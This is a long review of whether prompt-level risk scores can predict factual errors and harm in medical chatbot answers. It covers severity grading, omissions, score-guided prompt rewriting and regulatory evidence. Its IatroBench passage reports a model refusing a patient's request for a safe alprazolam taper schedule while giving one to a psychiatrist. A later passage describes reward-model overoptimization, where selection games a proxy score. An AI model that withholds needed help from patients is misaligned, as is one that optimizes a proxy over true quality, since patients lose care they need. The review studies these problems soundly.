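Factual errors and omissions share some warning signs. In 135 matched pairs, the prompts that led to omissions were longer than the successful ones (21.6 words against 12.9) and harder to read, much like the prompts that led to factual errors. A score trained on factual errors might therefore flag some prompts that lead to omissions, based on their wording, but still rank the crisis questions too low. All the answers came from Llama 3.3, so the gap may be different for current models.

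### How serious are the false statements?

A count of factual errors can also consist mostly of minor ones. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) asked five models 100 orthodontic questions and sorted the errors by what could happen if a clinician acted on them. An invented treatment protocol or a wrong number could change a patient's treatment. An invented appliance would mostly waste time, and an untraceable citation would make the answer harder to check.

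Of the 500 answers, 449 (89.8%) contained a hallucination, but only 65 (13.0%) contained one that could change treatment. Most of the other hallucinated answers had problems with citations, and 78 counted as hallucinations only because the automatic citation check had failed to run. If a clinic knew exactly which answers contained hallucinations and read only those, 14.5% of them would contain one that could change treatment, hardly more than the 13.0% it would find by reading answers at random.

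The overall hallucination rate ranged from 73% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 100% for Llama 3.3, while the rate of clinically consequential errors ranged from 10% to 16%. Much of the difference in the overall rate came from citations. Llama gave 10.8 citations per answer and Claude gave 3.0, and the check found no record of almost half of Llama's and 16% of Claude's.

Allaf and Ozcan conclude that the two measures rank the models differently, but the only change in order is that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 swap places. The gap between Claude and Llama shrinks from 27 percentage points to six, while the ratio of Llama's rate to Claude's grows from 1.4 to 1.6. The second ratio depends on just six questions. The study is therefore stronger evidence that a hallucination count doesn't identify the dangerous answers than that it is misleading about which model is safer.

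The results for individual questions matter more for a prompt score. The intraclass correlation, which measures how similar the models' results were on the same question, was 0.83 for clinically consequential errors and 0.07 for hallucinations of any kind. Almost every question produced a hallucination, so a score trained to predict any hallucination would learn little from these prompts. It would learn more if it were trained to predict the consequential errors.

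Part of that difference comes from the study's rules. The main category of consequential error, the invented protocol, could apply only to answers to the 45 questions that contained something invented. Allaf and Ozcan also devised the severity levels themselves, and no outside clinician rated the answers. Under the six definitions of a consequential error that Allaf and Ozcan tried, hallucinations of any kind were between 2.1 and 7.9 times as common as consequential errors.

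The share of errors that are serious can be much larger in other tasks. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) studied clinical notes written by language models in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, clinicians checked 12,999 sentences in that study and found a hallucination rate of 1.47%, and 44% of the hallucinations could have affected a patient's diagnosis or care. By contrast, *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* reports that individual errors had a low potential for harm on average, though it covers only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A prediction of factual error is more useful where a large share of the errors are serious, and a hospital can learn that share only by grading the severity of errors in its own kind of task.

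### Harm from what is missing

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, measured potential harm more directly. They compiled 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, for 100 cases based on primary care physicians' real requests for specialist advice. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant that the doctor should take it and 3 or less meant the opposite. Recommending an action rated 1, or failing to recommend one rated 9, was a potentially severe error. All three physicians had to agree that the harm would be severe.

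The latest version of the study covers 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources. According to the summary in *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors.

That 80% is partly due to the design of the test, which gives a model many necessary actions to miss. In the first version, which tested 31 models, omissions made up 76.6% of severe errors, compared with the 63.9% expected from choosing actions at random.

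The share of severe errors that a factual-error score would miss could be lower or higher than 80%. Some omissions come with a false statement that the score could catch, as when an answer omits a biopsy and wrongly describes it as unnecessary. On the other hand, a harmful recommendation may contain no false statement. In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug. GPT-5.5 advised canceling the next dose. Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended going ahead with extra precautions because she wanted to continue and had no alternatives. Wu and colleagues present Gemini's answer as the weaker one, and its main fault is poor judgment about risk, which a check of individual facts could miss.

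The study also included a reference program that offered only reassurance. It never recommended a wrong drug or an unnecessary test, but in the study's first version it had the potential for severe harm in about 29% of cases, compared with 9% to 22% for the models. Reducing errors by leaving more out of answers could therefore increase harm. Among 176 models and combinations of models, those that avoided actions of uncertain value were less likely to recommend everything necessary (a correlation of −0.69).

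These percentages are not rates of real injury, because they assume that a clinician treats the answer as complete, and because the automated grader often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Wu and colleagues chose the relative weights for mild, moderate and severe harm (1, 8 and 24) because those values gave a stable ranking of models, and did not derive them from patient outcomes.

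*Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* compares models' and doctors' ward-round records for patients with acute poisoning, and omissions were again the main difference. GPT-5.1's records had about as many fabrications as doctors' records (0.24 versus 0.28 per record) but more than twice as many omissions (1.45 versus 0.68). A hospital that counted only fabrications would conclude that the model did as well as its doctors. Inaccurate statements were also somewhat more common in GPT-5.1's records, but omissions accounted for about four fifths of its extra errors.

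#### When the model withholds information

Some omissions depend on who appears to be asking. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) contains medical scenarios in which a model's caution could itself cause harm. In one, a patient has taken a high dose of the sedative alprazolam for three years, has ten days of pills left, and can't find a doctor to prescribe more. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures, so the patient asks for a schedule for cutting down. Claude Opus refused to give one in all five answers, although it warned of the danger and suggested ways to get an emergency prescription. When the request came from a psychiatrist, it gave one all five times.

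Such a refusal contains no factual error, so a score for factual error would count it as a success. The refusal is partly defensible, because ten days is too short to come off the drug safely. Gringras kept only scenarios that had triggered such caution in at least four models during pilot tests, so the benchmark doesn't show how common that caution is in ordinary use.

Before a score can predict harmful omissions, evaluators need to agree on what counts as one. Claude Opus 4.6, following a detailed protocol written by a physician, found harmful omissions in 551 answers. Gemini 3 Flash, using a different rubric, found none in 477 of them (86.6%). Two physicians who used Gemini's rubric agreed with Gemini about as well as they agreed with each other, or better. Gringras therefore attributes the gap to that rubric, which is lenient toward refusals that refer the user elsewhere for help.

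### Scoring risky language instead of truth

The Risk-Sensitive Hallucination Score rates how risky an answer's language is and ignores whether the advice is correct. The original version, from *Beyond Accuracy*, searches for phrases of six kinds: treatment instructions, prohibitions, doses, advice about urgency, high-risk medicines and overconfident claims. Each phrase has a weight, which the paper's author, Savan Doshi, set by hand:

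score = total weight of the phrases found / (1 + log(1 + length of the answer))

Adjusting the score for length keeps long answers from scoring high just because they contain more phrases, but it also lowers the score of a harmful instruction in a long answer. If "stop taking" has a weight of 3, an answer containing it would score 0.61 at 50 word-pieces and 0.42 at 500 (using natural logarithms). An instruction to stop taking insulin would be no safer in the longer answer, despite the lower score.

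Doshi's newer version, in *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk*, replaces the phrase search with three LLM judges. They rate each kind of language from 0 to 5 by the harm that could result if the patient acted on it. "Stop your insulin" gets a 5, and a suggestion to try a saline rinse gets a 1. The highest rating becomes the overall score.

A more helpful answer can also score as riskier on urgency. A patient asked whether a migraine can last for days. One model warned that a migraine lasting more than 72 hours needs immediate medical attention, and the judges gave this an average of 3.7 for urgency. Another model left the warning out and got 0, although Doshi notes that leaving it out could delay care.

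#### What the near-zero correlation means

In October 2026, Doshi reported a near-zero rank correlation (−0.065, 95% confidence interval −0.18 to 0.05) between the score and what the paper calls the factual hallucination rate. The data were 300 answers from six small models to 50 patient questions.

Despite its name, that hallucination rate is closer to a measure of omissions. Physicians listed the claims that a good answer to each question must include, and the rate is the share of those claims that the answer did not support, as judged by a small language model. An entirely true answer that left out half of the claims would get 50%. A false statement about anything not on the list wouldn't raise the rate. Doshi also limited answers to 300 word-pieces, so some claims may be missing only because the limit cut the answer off.

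The result is therefore fairly direct evidence that risky language is only weakly related to whether an answer covers what physicians consider essential. It is much weaker evidence about false statements, which Doshi did not count separately.

Measurement noise could also hide a moderate correlation. The three judges' agreement on overall risk was only 0.48 by Krippendorff's alpha, which implies a reliability of about 0.73 for their average rating. If the automatic check of claims had a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of −0.30 would be measured as about −0.18, which is at the edge of the confidence interval.

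The evidence here doesn't justify using a measure of factual-error risk in place of a measure of harm risk, or the reverse. An accurate answer can still contain an instruction that is dangerous for a particular patient, and a cautiously worded answer can still be false or incomplete.

The low correlation also doesn't show that the score measures harm, since a random number would be uncorrelated with factual error too. Doshi cites evidence that the advice in question can injure people. In one study, the rate of dangerous blood clots rose from 1.0 to 21.6 per 100 patient-years when patients interrupted their anticoagulants. That is a good reason to worry about a chatbot telling someone to stop taking one, but it doesn't show that answers with higher scores injure more people. Doshi was still collecting clinicians' ratings to check the score when the paper came out. The score remains an unproven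 surrogate for harm until someone links it to what happens to patients.

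## What happens when prompts are generated or chosen by their score?

Choosing prompts by a risk score improves the scores more than it reduces the true risk. If the selection is strict enough, the chosen prompts can even be riskier than ones chosen less strictly. Such strict selection is practical because language models can easily write thousands of drafts. There is little good evidence that score-guided rewriting prevents errors, partly because the main study used the same score to guide the rewriting and to evaluate the results.

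### How models write clinical prompts

Researchers who generate clinical prompts usually start with a structured description of a patient and have a model turn it into text. For their mental health prompts, Liu and colleagues combined a patient profile, a topic the patient wants to know about, and a writing style such as "formal" or "with excessive capitalization". To get the topics, they asked 20 patients and clinicians what people might ask a medical chatbot, then had a model extend the list to 79. With 518 patient profiles and 48 styles, this produced 3.2 million prompts. These prompts are much less varied than you might expect from their number, since they all come from the same 79 topics.

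An older method is to fill in templates. Lopez-Martinez and Bafna (2024), in *Detecting sensitive medical responses in general purpose large language models*, inserted drug names and disease descriptions into 40 templates, producing 4.7 million prompts. The prompts were repetitive, so the researchers had Anthropic's Claude 2 rephrase them in the voices of five kinds of user.

Automatic filters and expert reviewers then remove implausible prompts. For *PatientAgentBench* (2026), clinicians rated the realism of each synthetic patient on a scale where 5 meant indistinguishable from a real health record. Such checks can catch an unrealistic patient, but they can't show whether the mix of patients is right, because each patient in a skewed mix may still be realistic. When GPT-4o wrote patient queries for *Retrieval-augmented reasoning with lean language models* (2025), it produced too many female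 patients until the researchers specified the sex in advance.

Filters can also remove things that real patients do. Ni and colleagues found almost no contradictions in their prompts and suggest that their realism checks may be the reason.

### How generated prompts differ from what patients write

A single generated message can pass for one from a real patient. In *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?*, Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues (2026) created 44 virtual patients with GPT-4o. People trying to tell the virtual patients' replies from those of real patients recognized the virtual ones less often than they would have by guessing.

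Differences between synthetic and real messages are easier to see across many messages. According to *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), synthetic conversations had about the same average emotional tone as real ones, but the synthetic patients' emotions stayed stable while real people's shifted. In a Danish question-answering system studied in *The Coverage Illusion* (2026), real queries averaged 7 words and only 21% were well-formed sentences, while queries written by GPT-5.2 averaged 21.5 words. When instructed to write keywords, GPT-3.5 matched the real length but almost never produced one-word queries, which made up 8.8% of real queries. That system wasn't medical, but Draelos and colleagues also describe patients' questions as often short and missing critical clinical context.

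Missing context can change the answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 UK adults medical scenarios and had most of them consult a chatbot. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out some of the necessary information. When language models played the patients, the results were better than with real people, and the two sets of results were only weakly correlated. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes the same problem outside medicine. Its 31 user simulators were too cooperative, which made AI agents look more successful than they were with 451 real participants.

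The mental health study's classifier predicted a higher risk of factual errors for prompts based on real forum posts, which is the most direct evidence on such errors. GPT-4o had rewritten even those prompts, so messages in patients' own words might differ more. But the evidence is weak, because the classifier's accuracy is unknown and the study mentions no difference in source in the matched comparison. If the pattern is real, a score calibrated on fully generated prompts would underestimate the risk of real ones.

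### Choosing the best of 16 drafts

Suppose a model writes 16 drafts of a prompt and a program keeps the one with the lowest risk score. The score has a correlation of 0.3 with the true risk, and both follow normal distributions. The best of 16 random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations better than the mean, so:

expected reduction in true risk = 0.3 × 1.77 = 0.53 standard deviations

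If the drafts' true error rates average 10% with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the chosen draft has an expected error rate of 8.4%. But a score with the same average and spread as the true error rates would estimate the chosen draft's error rate at 4.7%. The chosen draft also has about a 29% chance of having a higher error rate than the average draft.

Calibration would fix the misleading number but wouldn't improve the choice of draft. A calibrated score with the same correlation would vary by only 0.9 points across the drafts and would correctly give the chosen one about 8.4%.

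Even a correlation of 0.3 may be optimistic for this use. A score can reach 0.3 across a hospital's prompts just by being higher for medication questions, which are riskier than administrative ones. That doesn't help in choosing among 16 drafts of one question, because they are all about the same topic. The choice depends on the correlation among drafts of the same question, which could be close to zero.

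### When more selection makes things worse

The calculation also assumes that the score and the true risk are related in the same way at the extremes. Under that assumption, the best-scoring of 1,000 drafts would reduce the true risk by 0.97 standard deviations. But suppose the relation reverses for scores more than two standard deviations better than average, perhaps because those drafts are so short that they leave out the patient's symptoms. The best-scoring of 16 drafts would then reduce the true risk by about 0.45 standard deviations, and the best-scoring of 1,000 by only 0.23, even though its score would be better.

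This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in language models. A large "gold" model stood in for human judges, and smaller models learned to imitate its preferences. The researchers then picked the answer that a small model liked best out of as many as 60,000, and checked what the gold model thought of it. The gold score first rose and then fell, following:

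gold score = d × (α − βd)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data, and d measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the model would normally write. For the best of n answers, d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n). The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. If the peak came at 16 answers, the gain would be gone by about 4,200 answers.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to selection picking answers unlike those the small model was trained on. For example, a model may learn that longer answers are better, which is true of ordinary answers, and then give high scores to extremely long answers that are not better.

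More training data allows more selection, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models, selecting from up to 8,192 answers. They proved that, when quality is normally distributed, the amount of training data limits the true gain, however strong the selection. In their tests, the best achievable gain grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of training comparisons. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth.

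These researchers selected answers rather than prompts, and a model supplied the "true" grades, so their numbers don't carry over to clinical prompts, though the practical lesson probably does. Aouad and colleagues could find the peak only because they had the gold scores. A hospital that sees only the risk score would have no sign that it had passed the peak. A score trained on a few hundred graded answers is also unlikely to stay reliable in a search through thousands of drafts.

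### HalluciBot's rewriting results

Watson and colleagues used HalluciBot to improve questions as well as to score them. They had gpt-3.5-turbo rewrite about 11,200 test questions that HalluciBot had flagged as likely to cause errors. Some versions also used HalluciBot's prediction of whether repeated answers would agree.

| Rewriting method | Flagged questions that HalluciBot now called safe | Multiple-choice questions with at least one right answer |
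|---|---|---|
| One rewrite, no feedback from HalluciBot | 14.8% | 92.9% |
| One rewrite, with feedback | 30.2% | 94.3% |
| One rewrite, with feedback and predicted agreement | 31.9% | 90.2% |
| Best of several rewrites | 50.6% | 95.2% |
| Best of several, with predicted agreement | 51.4% | 95.7% |

HalluciBot both chose the rewrites and judged them, so extra attempts alone could explain the increase from 30.2% to 50.6%. If each rewrite had a 30.2% chance of passing, two independent rewrites would give a 51% chance that at least one passed, even if no rewrite made an error less likely.

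The last column uses real answers, but it counts a question as right if any of several answers is right, whereas a patient normally gets only one. Someone guessing at random with five tries would reach 76% on questions with four options and 97% on yes-or-no questions. Across all the multiple-choice questions, with no selection by HalluciBot, gpt-3.5-turbo had at least one right answer in six on 91.6%, but got only 76.3% right on the original wording. The flagged questions are probably harder, so the 91.6% isn't a fair baseline for the 95.2%, but it shows how lenient the measure is.

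The first and third rows are the most worrying. The share of questions that HalluciBot classified as safe more than doubled, from 14.8% to 31.9%, while the share answered correctly fell by 2.7 percentage points. With this many questions, these changes are unlikely to be due to chance. The results for open questions were better, since answers became more similar to the reference answers, but a similar answer can still be wrong.

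An independent test would measure how often a single answer is wrong, using graders who don't know which version of the question produced it. It would compare the original question, the rewrite HalluciBot chose, and a rewrite picked at random. Including the random rewrite would separate the effect of HalluciBot's choice from the effect of rewriting at all.

### Rewriting judged by the answers

*No One Size Fits All* (Cho, Watson and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, reports a test closer to this. They compared five ways of rewriting questions for GPT-4o on 16 question sets and graded the answers. Average accuracy was 68.1% with no rewriting and 68.2% with either paraphrasing or simplifying. Defining technical terms reduced it to 65.8%. Adding details to the question reduced it to 61.9%, and was worse than no rewriting on 15 of the 16 sets.

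A program that used graded answers to learn which rewrite suited each kind of question did much better, at 76.6%. However, GPT-4o had answered all of these questions correctly in their original wording but got them wrong in one to three of five rewordings. In early trials with the original wordings, rewriting rarely helped.

Another program, which ignored the question's wording, reached 75.6% and beat each of the five rewriting methods on all 16 sets. Such a program can only mix the five methods, so on questions in random order it shouldn't beat the best of them on average. Some other difference between the runs probably explains much of the gain. The study is therefore better evidence that a fixed rewriting rule doesn't help than that choosing rewrites by wording does help.

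### When the same model writes, answers and scores

In many of these experiments, one model did several jobs. GPT-3.5 did all the writing and answering for HalluciBot. For Cho and colleagues, GPT-4o identified the wording features, rewrote the questions, answered them and judged the answers. For Liu and colleagues, one Llama model wrote the prompts, answered some of them and judged answers.

Generating prompts with a model or choosing them by their score can hide errors. If a model has learned the wrong daily limit for a drug, say 8 grams, it may include that limit in a prompt as background. A scorer from the same family, trained on much the same text, may not flag it. Suppose 10% of generated prompts contain a false medical detail and the scorer catches 80% of them. Removing those lowers the share to about 2% of the remaining prompts. But if the same scorer checks the remaining prompts again,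 it will probably find no errors, and the set will look clean.

Cho and colleagues checked their judge on questions labeled by people, and it separated right from wrong answers very well (AUROC 0.973). They also report strong agreement with "out-of-family" judges, but those judges and GPT-4o are all OpenAI models. Neither check shows whether the rewrites introduced false details.

None of these studies varied the writer's model family independently of the scorer's, so the size of the problem is unknown. A scorer from another company would probably help, but only partly, because models from different families also make many of the same mistakes.

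### Adding what is missing

The case for rewriting is strongest when a prompt lacks necessary information. Watson and colleagues found that answers to vague questions had more errors, and accuracy usually fell when researchers removed clinical details from exam questions. In Bean and colleagues' study, three models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given a complete scenario, but 66% to 73% of the time in conversations with people. Missing information may not explain the whole gap, since the people didn't always ask for a list of possible conditions.

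The new detail has to be true, though, and a rewriting program that works only from the question has no source for it. If a parent asks for the dose of amoxicillin without mentioning a child, the program could make the question more specific by adding "for an adult". A score that rewards specificity would improve, but the answer could be dangerous for the child. This may partly explain why expanding questions did so badly for Cho and colleagues.

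The missing details have to come from the patient or the medical record. In 7 of the 16 conversations that began with incomplete information, the person mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked. A score that detects missing information could trigger a follow-up question instead of an automatic rewrite. Nobody seems to have tested whether this reduces factual errors, but it doesn't require a model to guess details such as the patient's age.

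## What can a score be used for, and what test must it pass?

How much evidence a risk score needs depends on what happens when the score is wrong. A score only moderately better than chance can help a clinic decide which answers its experts should read first. Letting answers reach patients without expert review requires far stronger evidence: thousands of expert-graded answers to low-scored prompts, with almost no failures among them. Sending risky prompts to a better system or flagging them for rewording requires more evidence than the first use but less than the second.

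### Choosing what experts read first

Suppose a clinic's chatbot answers 1,000 prompts and 65 of the answers contain a factual error. This 6.5% error rate matches the overall rate in Ni and colleagues' mental health study. The clinic's score has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 70%, so it flags 52 of the prompts that led to errors and about 281 of the 935 that didn't. Experts who read the answers to all 333 flagged prompts find 52 errors. They miss the other 13, which are about 2% of the answers to the 667 unflagged prompts. If they had read a random third of the answers instead, they would have found about 22 errors and missed 43.

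This example is optimistic. If scores follow bell curves of equal width for failures and successes, 80% sensitivity at 70% specificity corresponds to an AUROC of 0.83. The best text-only assessor that Zhou and colleagues tested reached 0.75 on unfamiliar benchmarks, and ranking the mental health prompts by topic alone gives about 0.63. The table shows what scores of each quality would achieve at the same specificity.

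| How the clinic chooses | Answers read | Errors found | Errors missed | Error rate among unread answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 333 | 22 | 43 | 6.5% |
| Score with AUROC 0.63 | 312 | 31 | 34 | 4.9% |
| Score with AUROC 0.75 | 324 | 43 | 22 | 3.2% |
| Score with AUROC 0.83 | 333 | 52 | 13 | 1.9% |

Using even the weakest score to choose which answers to review finds more errors than choosing at random. If the clinic could only ever read a third of its answers, a poor score mainly wastes experts' time, so the evidence for it can be modest. The clinic needs graded answers to both flagged and unflagged prompts, showing that answers to flagged prompts contain errors more often. Measuring a sensitivity of 80% to within 10 percentage points takes about 61 errors, so the clinic would have to grade answers to roughly 950 prompts.

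Whether to check the unflagged answers too is a separate decision. At the $4 per check assumed earlier, checking the 333 flagged answers costs about $1,330, or about $26 per error found. Checking the other 667 would cost about $2,670 and find 13 more errors, at about $205 each. A clinic that thinks catching an average error is worth more than $205 should check every answer if it has the staff.

How risky a "low-risk" prompt is also depends on the clinic's overall error rate. If that rate were 20% and the score's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, 6.7% of the answers to low-scored prompts would be wrong, which is slightly higher than the overall error rate in the original example.

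### Sending risky prompts to a better system

If a stronger model, or the same model with a search engine, made half as many errors, sending it the 333 flagged prompts would reduce the total from 65 errors to 39. Sending it all 1,000 would leave about 33, so sending only the flagged prompts gives 80% of the benefit for a third of the extra cost. But answers are usually cheap to generate, so selecting prompts this way makes sense mainly when the better system is slow or expensive.

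A risky prompt that the score misses gets the same answer it would have received without the score. The second system may do no better on the flagged prompts, since many models get some of the same questions wrong. Its overall accuracy is therefore not enough evidence, and the clinic has to compare both systems' answers to the same flagged prompts.

The test should count omissions as well as errors, because a system can avoid false statements by saying less. *CareGuardAI* (Nasarian, Neog and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sorts each patient's question into one of six risk categories and can ask for missing details, such as whether the patient is pregnant. GPT-4o-mini then writes an answer under instructions suited to the category. Two evaluators based on Llama 3.1 rate the answer for clinical safety and for hallucination, and the system releases it only if both ratings are 2 or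 lower. The system therefore still checks the answer after sorting the prompt. The whole process takes about 14 seconds on average.

In the paper's main example, a woman who is six months pregnant asks whether she can take aspirin. Without the safeguards, GPT-4o-mini told her to consult her doctor and added that low-dose aspirin may be recommended for women at risk of preeclampsia but that higher doses are usually inadvisable. With the safeguards, it left out both details and told her to ask her obstetrician or midwife. Nasarian and colleagues count the second answer as safer. It is also less informative, which a comparison of factual errors alone would not show.

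### Flagging prompts for rewording

Rewording flagged prompts can introduce errors, because most of them would have worked unchanged. In the example, 281 of the 333 flagged prompts produced error-free answers. If rewording fixed 30% of the 52 failures, it would remove about 16 errors, but if it also caused errors in 6% of the 281 successes, it would add about 17. A hospital that runs a reworded template on thousands of patient records would repeat any new mistake thousands of times.

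There may also be limited room for improvement. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) asked language models 1,664 questions about the records of 183 patients who had breast cancer screening or treatment. Each question came in two wordings with the same meaning. The most accurate model, Llama 3.1 70B, answered 95.3% correctly in one wording and 94.2% in the other, and 2.9% of its outputs contained clinically significant errors.

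In 0.96% of responses, one wording led to a correct answer and the other to a clinically significant error. Switching to the better wording could therefore have prevented at most about a third of the serious errors. Neither wording was consistently better across models, so a general rule for choosing between them would not have helped much.

To justify rewording prompts, a clinic needs to grade the model's answers from before and after the change, since lower scores alone are not enough. The test has to include prompts that worked well originally.

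### Releasing answers without review

A missed prompt is most costly when the score decides which answers nobody checks. The clinic then needs to know the failure rate among low-scored prompts, and a simple rule shows how much grading that takes. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that would produce it only 5% of the time:

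(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no failures in 300 graded answers, the clinic can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. To lower the limit to 0.1%, it needs about 3,000 answers without a failure, which would cost $12,000 to check at $4 each.

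Even a good score could easily fail this test. If the true failure rate were 0.05%, half the 0.1% limit, there would be only a 22% chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 answers. One failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of answers, so the clinic would then need about 4,700 answers to keep the bound below 0.1%.

Ruling out a bad score takes much less grading than confirming a good one. The score in the worked example leaves an error rate of about 2%, so graders would find the first failure after about 50 answers on average, and would have only a 5% chance of finding none in 150. To reach an error rate of 0.1% at the same specificity, the score's sensitivity would need to rise from 80% to 99%.

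The rule also assumes that the answers are independent, but ten answers to each of 300 prompts are not. If the correlation between answers to the same prompt were 0.5, those 3,000 answers would carry about as much information as 545 independent ones, and the limit would be 0.55%. The prompts must also be a random sample of those scored as low-risk. If graders missed one failure in five, the limit would rise from 0.1% to 0.125%. Harmful omissions must also count as failures.

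A failure rate of 0.1% may still be too high. A service that releases 100,000 answers a year at that rate would release about 100 failures, and whether that is acceptable depends on how serious they are.

### What an adequate study would look like

The study should use a random sample of real prompts from the setting where the clinic will use the score. It also has to fix the exact model and settings, because a model's name is not specific enough. Hospitals often compress a model by storing its numbers less precisely, to fit it on cheaper hardware. Saukkoriipi and colleagues found that 8-bit compression cut Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy from 95.3% to 65.1%, while 4-bit compression, which is stronger, cut it only to 92.1%. A score tested on the uncompressed model could be badly wrong for the 8-bit version.

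Some prompts need several answers, since a model that answers correctly once may still err occasionally. But for bounding the failure rate, grading more prompts helps more than grading repeated answers to the same prompts. A sensible compromise is to grade one answer to every sampled prompt and several answers to each prompt in a random subset.

Qualified graders should record errors and omissions, and the severity of each, without knowing the risk scores. At least two people should grade some of the same answers independently, so that readers can see how often the graders agree.

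The researchers must choose the cutoff before they see any grades. Otherwise they could always place it just below the lowest-scored failure and report that no low-scored prompt failed. The main result should be the number of failures and serious failures among low-scored prompts, with an upper limit for each rate. Correlation with expert ratings can't replace these numbers, because a few dangerous prompts with low scores barely change the correlation.

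The study also has to be repeated whenever the model changes, because the old scores may not fit the new model. If the score is used to release answers without review, each repeat could require another 3,000 graded answers.

### What reporting guidelines ask for

Two sets of guidelines from 2025 cover much of this design, though neither is specifically about scoring prompts. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) lists 19 main items that medical studies of language models should report. These items include the model's version, the settings used to generate text, how the researchers designed the prompts, the assessors' qualifications and how closely they agreed, and results after any model update. For models that classify or forecast, researchers should also explain how they chose their thresholds.

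Following this list makes a study easier to judge but doesn't make its score safe. For example, one item is the correlation between an automatic measure and human evaluation, where applicable. A study could satisfy that item by reporting a correlation of only 0.4.

Many studies leave out basic details. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* reviewed eight studies, none of which published its prompts in full. Only one cited TRIPOD-LLM. Without the full prompts, other researchers can't recompute a text-only score or check whether it would have flagged the failures in those studies.

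Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025), in *PROBAST+AI*, provide 34 questions for judging prediction models in healthcare, 18 of them about how researchers tested the model. The tool is for models that predict health outcomes in people, so it applies to prompts only by analogy, but several questions fit well:

- **Were the predictors available when the model would be used?** A score that uses any part of the answer fails this test if its purpose is to predict errors in advance.
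- **Did the test data keep the natural balance of outcomes?** With the worked example's sensitivity and specificity, 73% of flagged prompts would be real failures in a test set where half the answers were wrong. At an error rate of 6.5%, only 16% would be.
- **Did the researchers avoid data leakage?** Leakage means that information from the training data gets into the test. Two wordings of the same question, one in each set, could cause it.

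One question Moons and colleagues ask is whether researchers assessed outcomes without knowing the predictors. This needs adapting for a text-only score, because the predictors are the words of the prompt, which graders have to read to judge the answer. The workable equivalent is to hide the score from the graders.

The tool also includes questions about calibration, discrimination (which AUROC measures) and net benefit. Net benefit weighs the errors found against the unnecessary reviews, much like the comparison above of $26 and $205 per error. Like TRIPOD-LLM, the tool sets no failure rate that a model must meet.

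### What US regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as a device. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until October 19. The FDA states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and doesn't set out what evidence it expects from manufacturers. The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. The law firm Covington & Burling warns in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that formal policy could still be months or years away.

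*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) proposes judging risk by what the software does and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output. Its four levels of activity are giving information, directing someone's action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting fully autonomously. A score that only reorders a reviewer's reading list would probably add little risk on this scale, but one that decides which answers skip review removes supervision, so it could move the whole product toward the high-risk end.

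A manufacturer would have to evaluate the finished product, not only the language model inside it. A risk score that controls what patients see would presumably be tested as part of the product. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that sells regulatory services, reports that the proposed methods include repeated runs, paraphrased inputs and acceptance criteria set in advance. Graders, whether people or language models, would have to be independent of both the manufacturer and the developer of the product's language model. The FDA has not set the number of test cases and has asked for advice on it.

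One proposed method, shadow deployment, runs the software on real cases without letting its outputs affect care. It suits risk scores particularly well. A clinic could use the score to mark the answers it would have released without review, while clinicians continued to read all of them. This would produce thousands of graded low-scored answers with little extra work, though the clinicians would have to record failures carefully and not see the marks.

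FDA rules already distinguish between software for clinicians and software for patients. Some decision-support software for clinicians is not a regulated device. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) lists one condition as clinicians being able to independently review the basis for the software's recommendations. A score such as "risk: 0.7" with no explanation gives them no basis to review. Decision-support software for patients and caregivers generally counts as a device, according to the training organization CITI Program.

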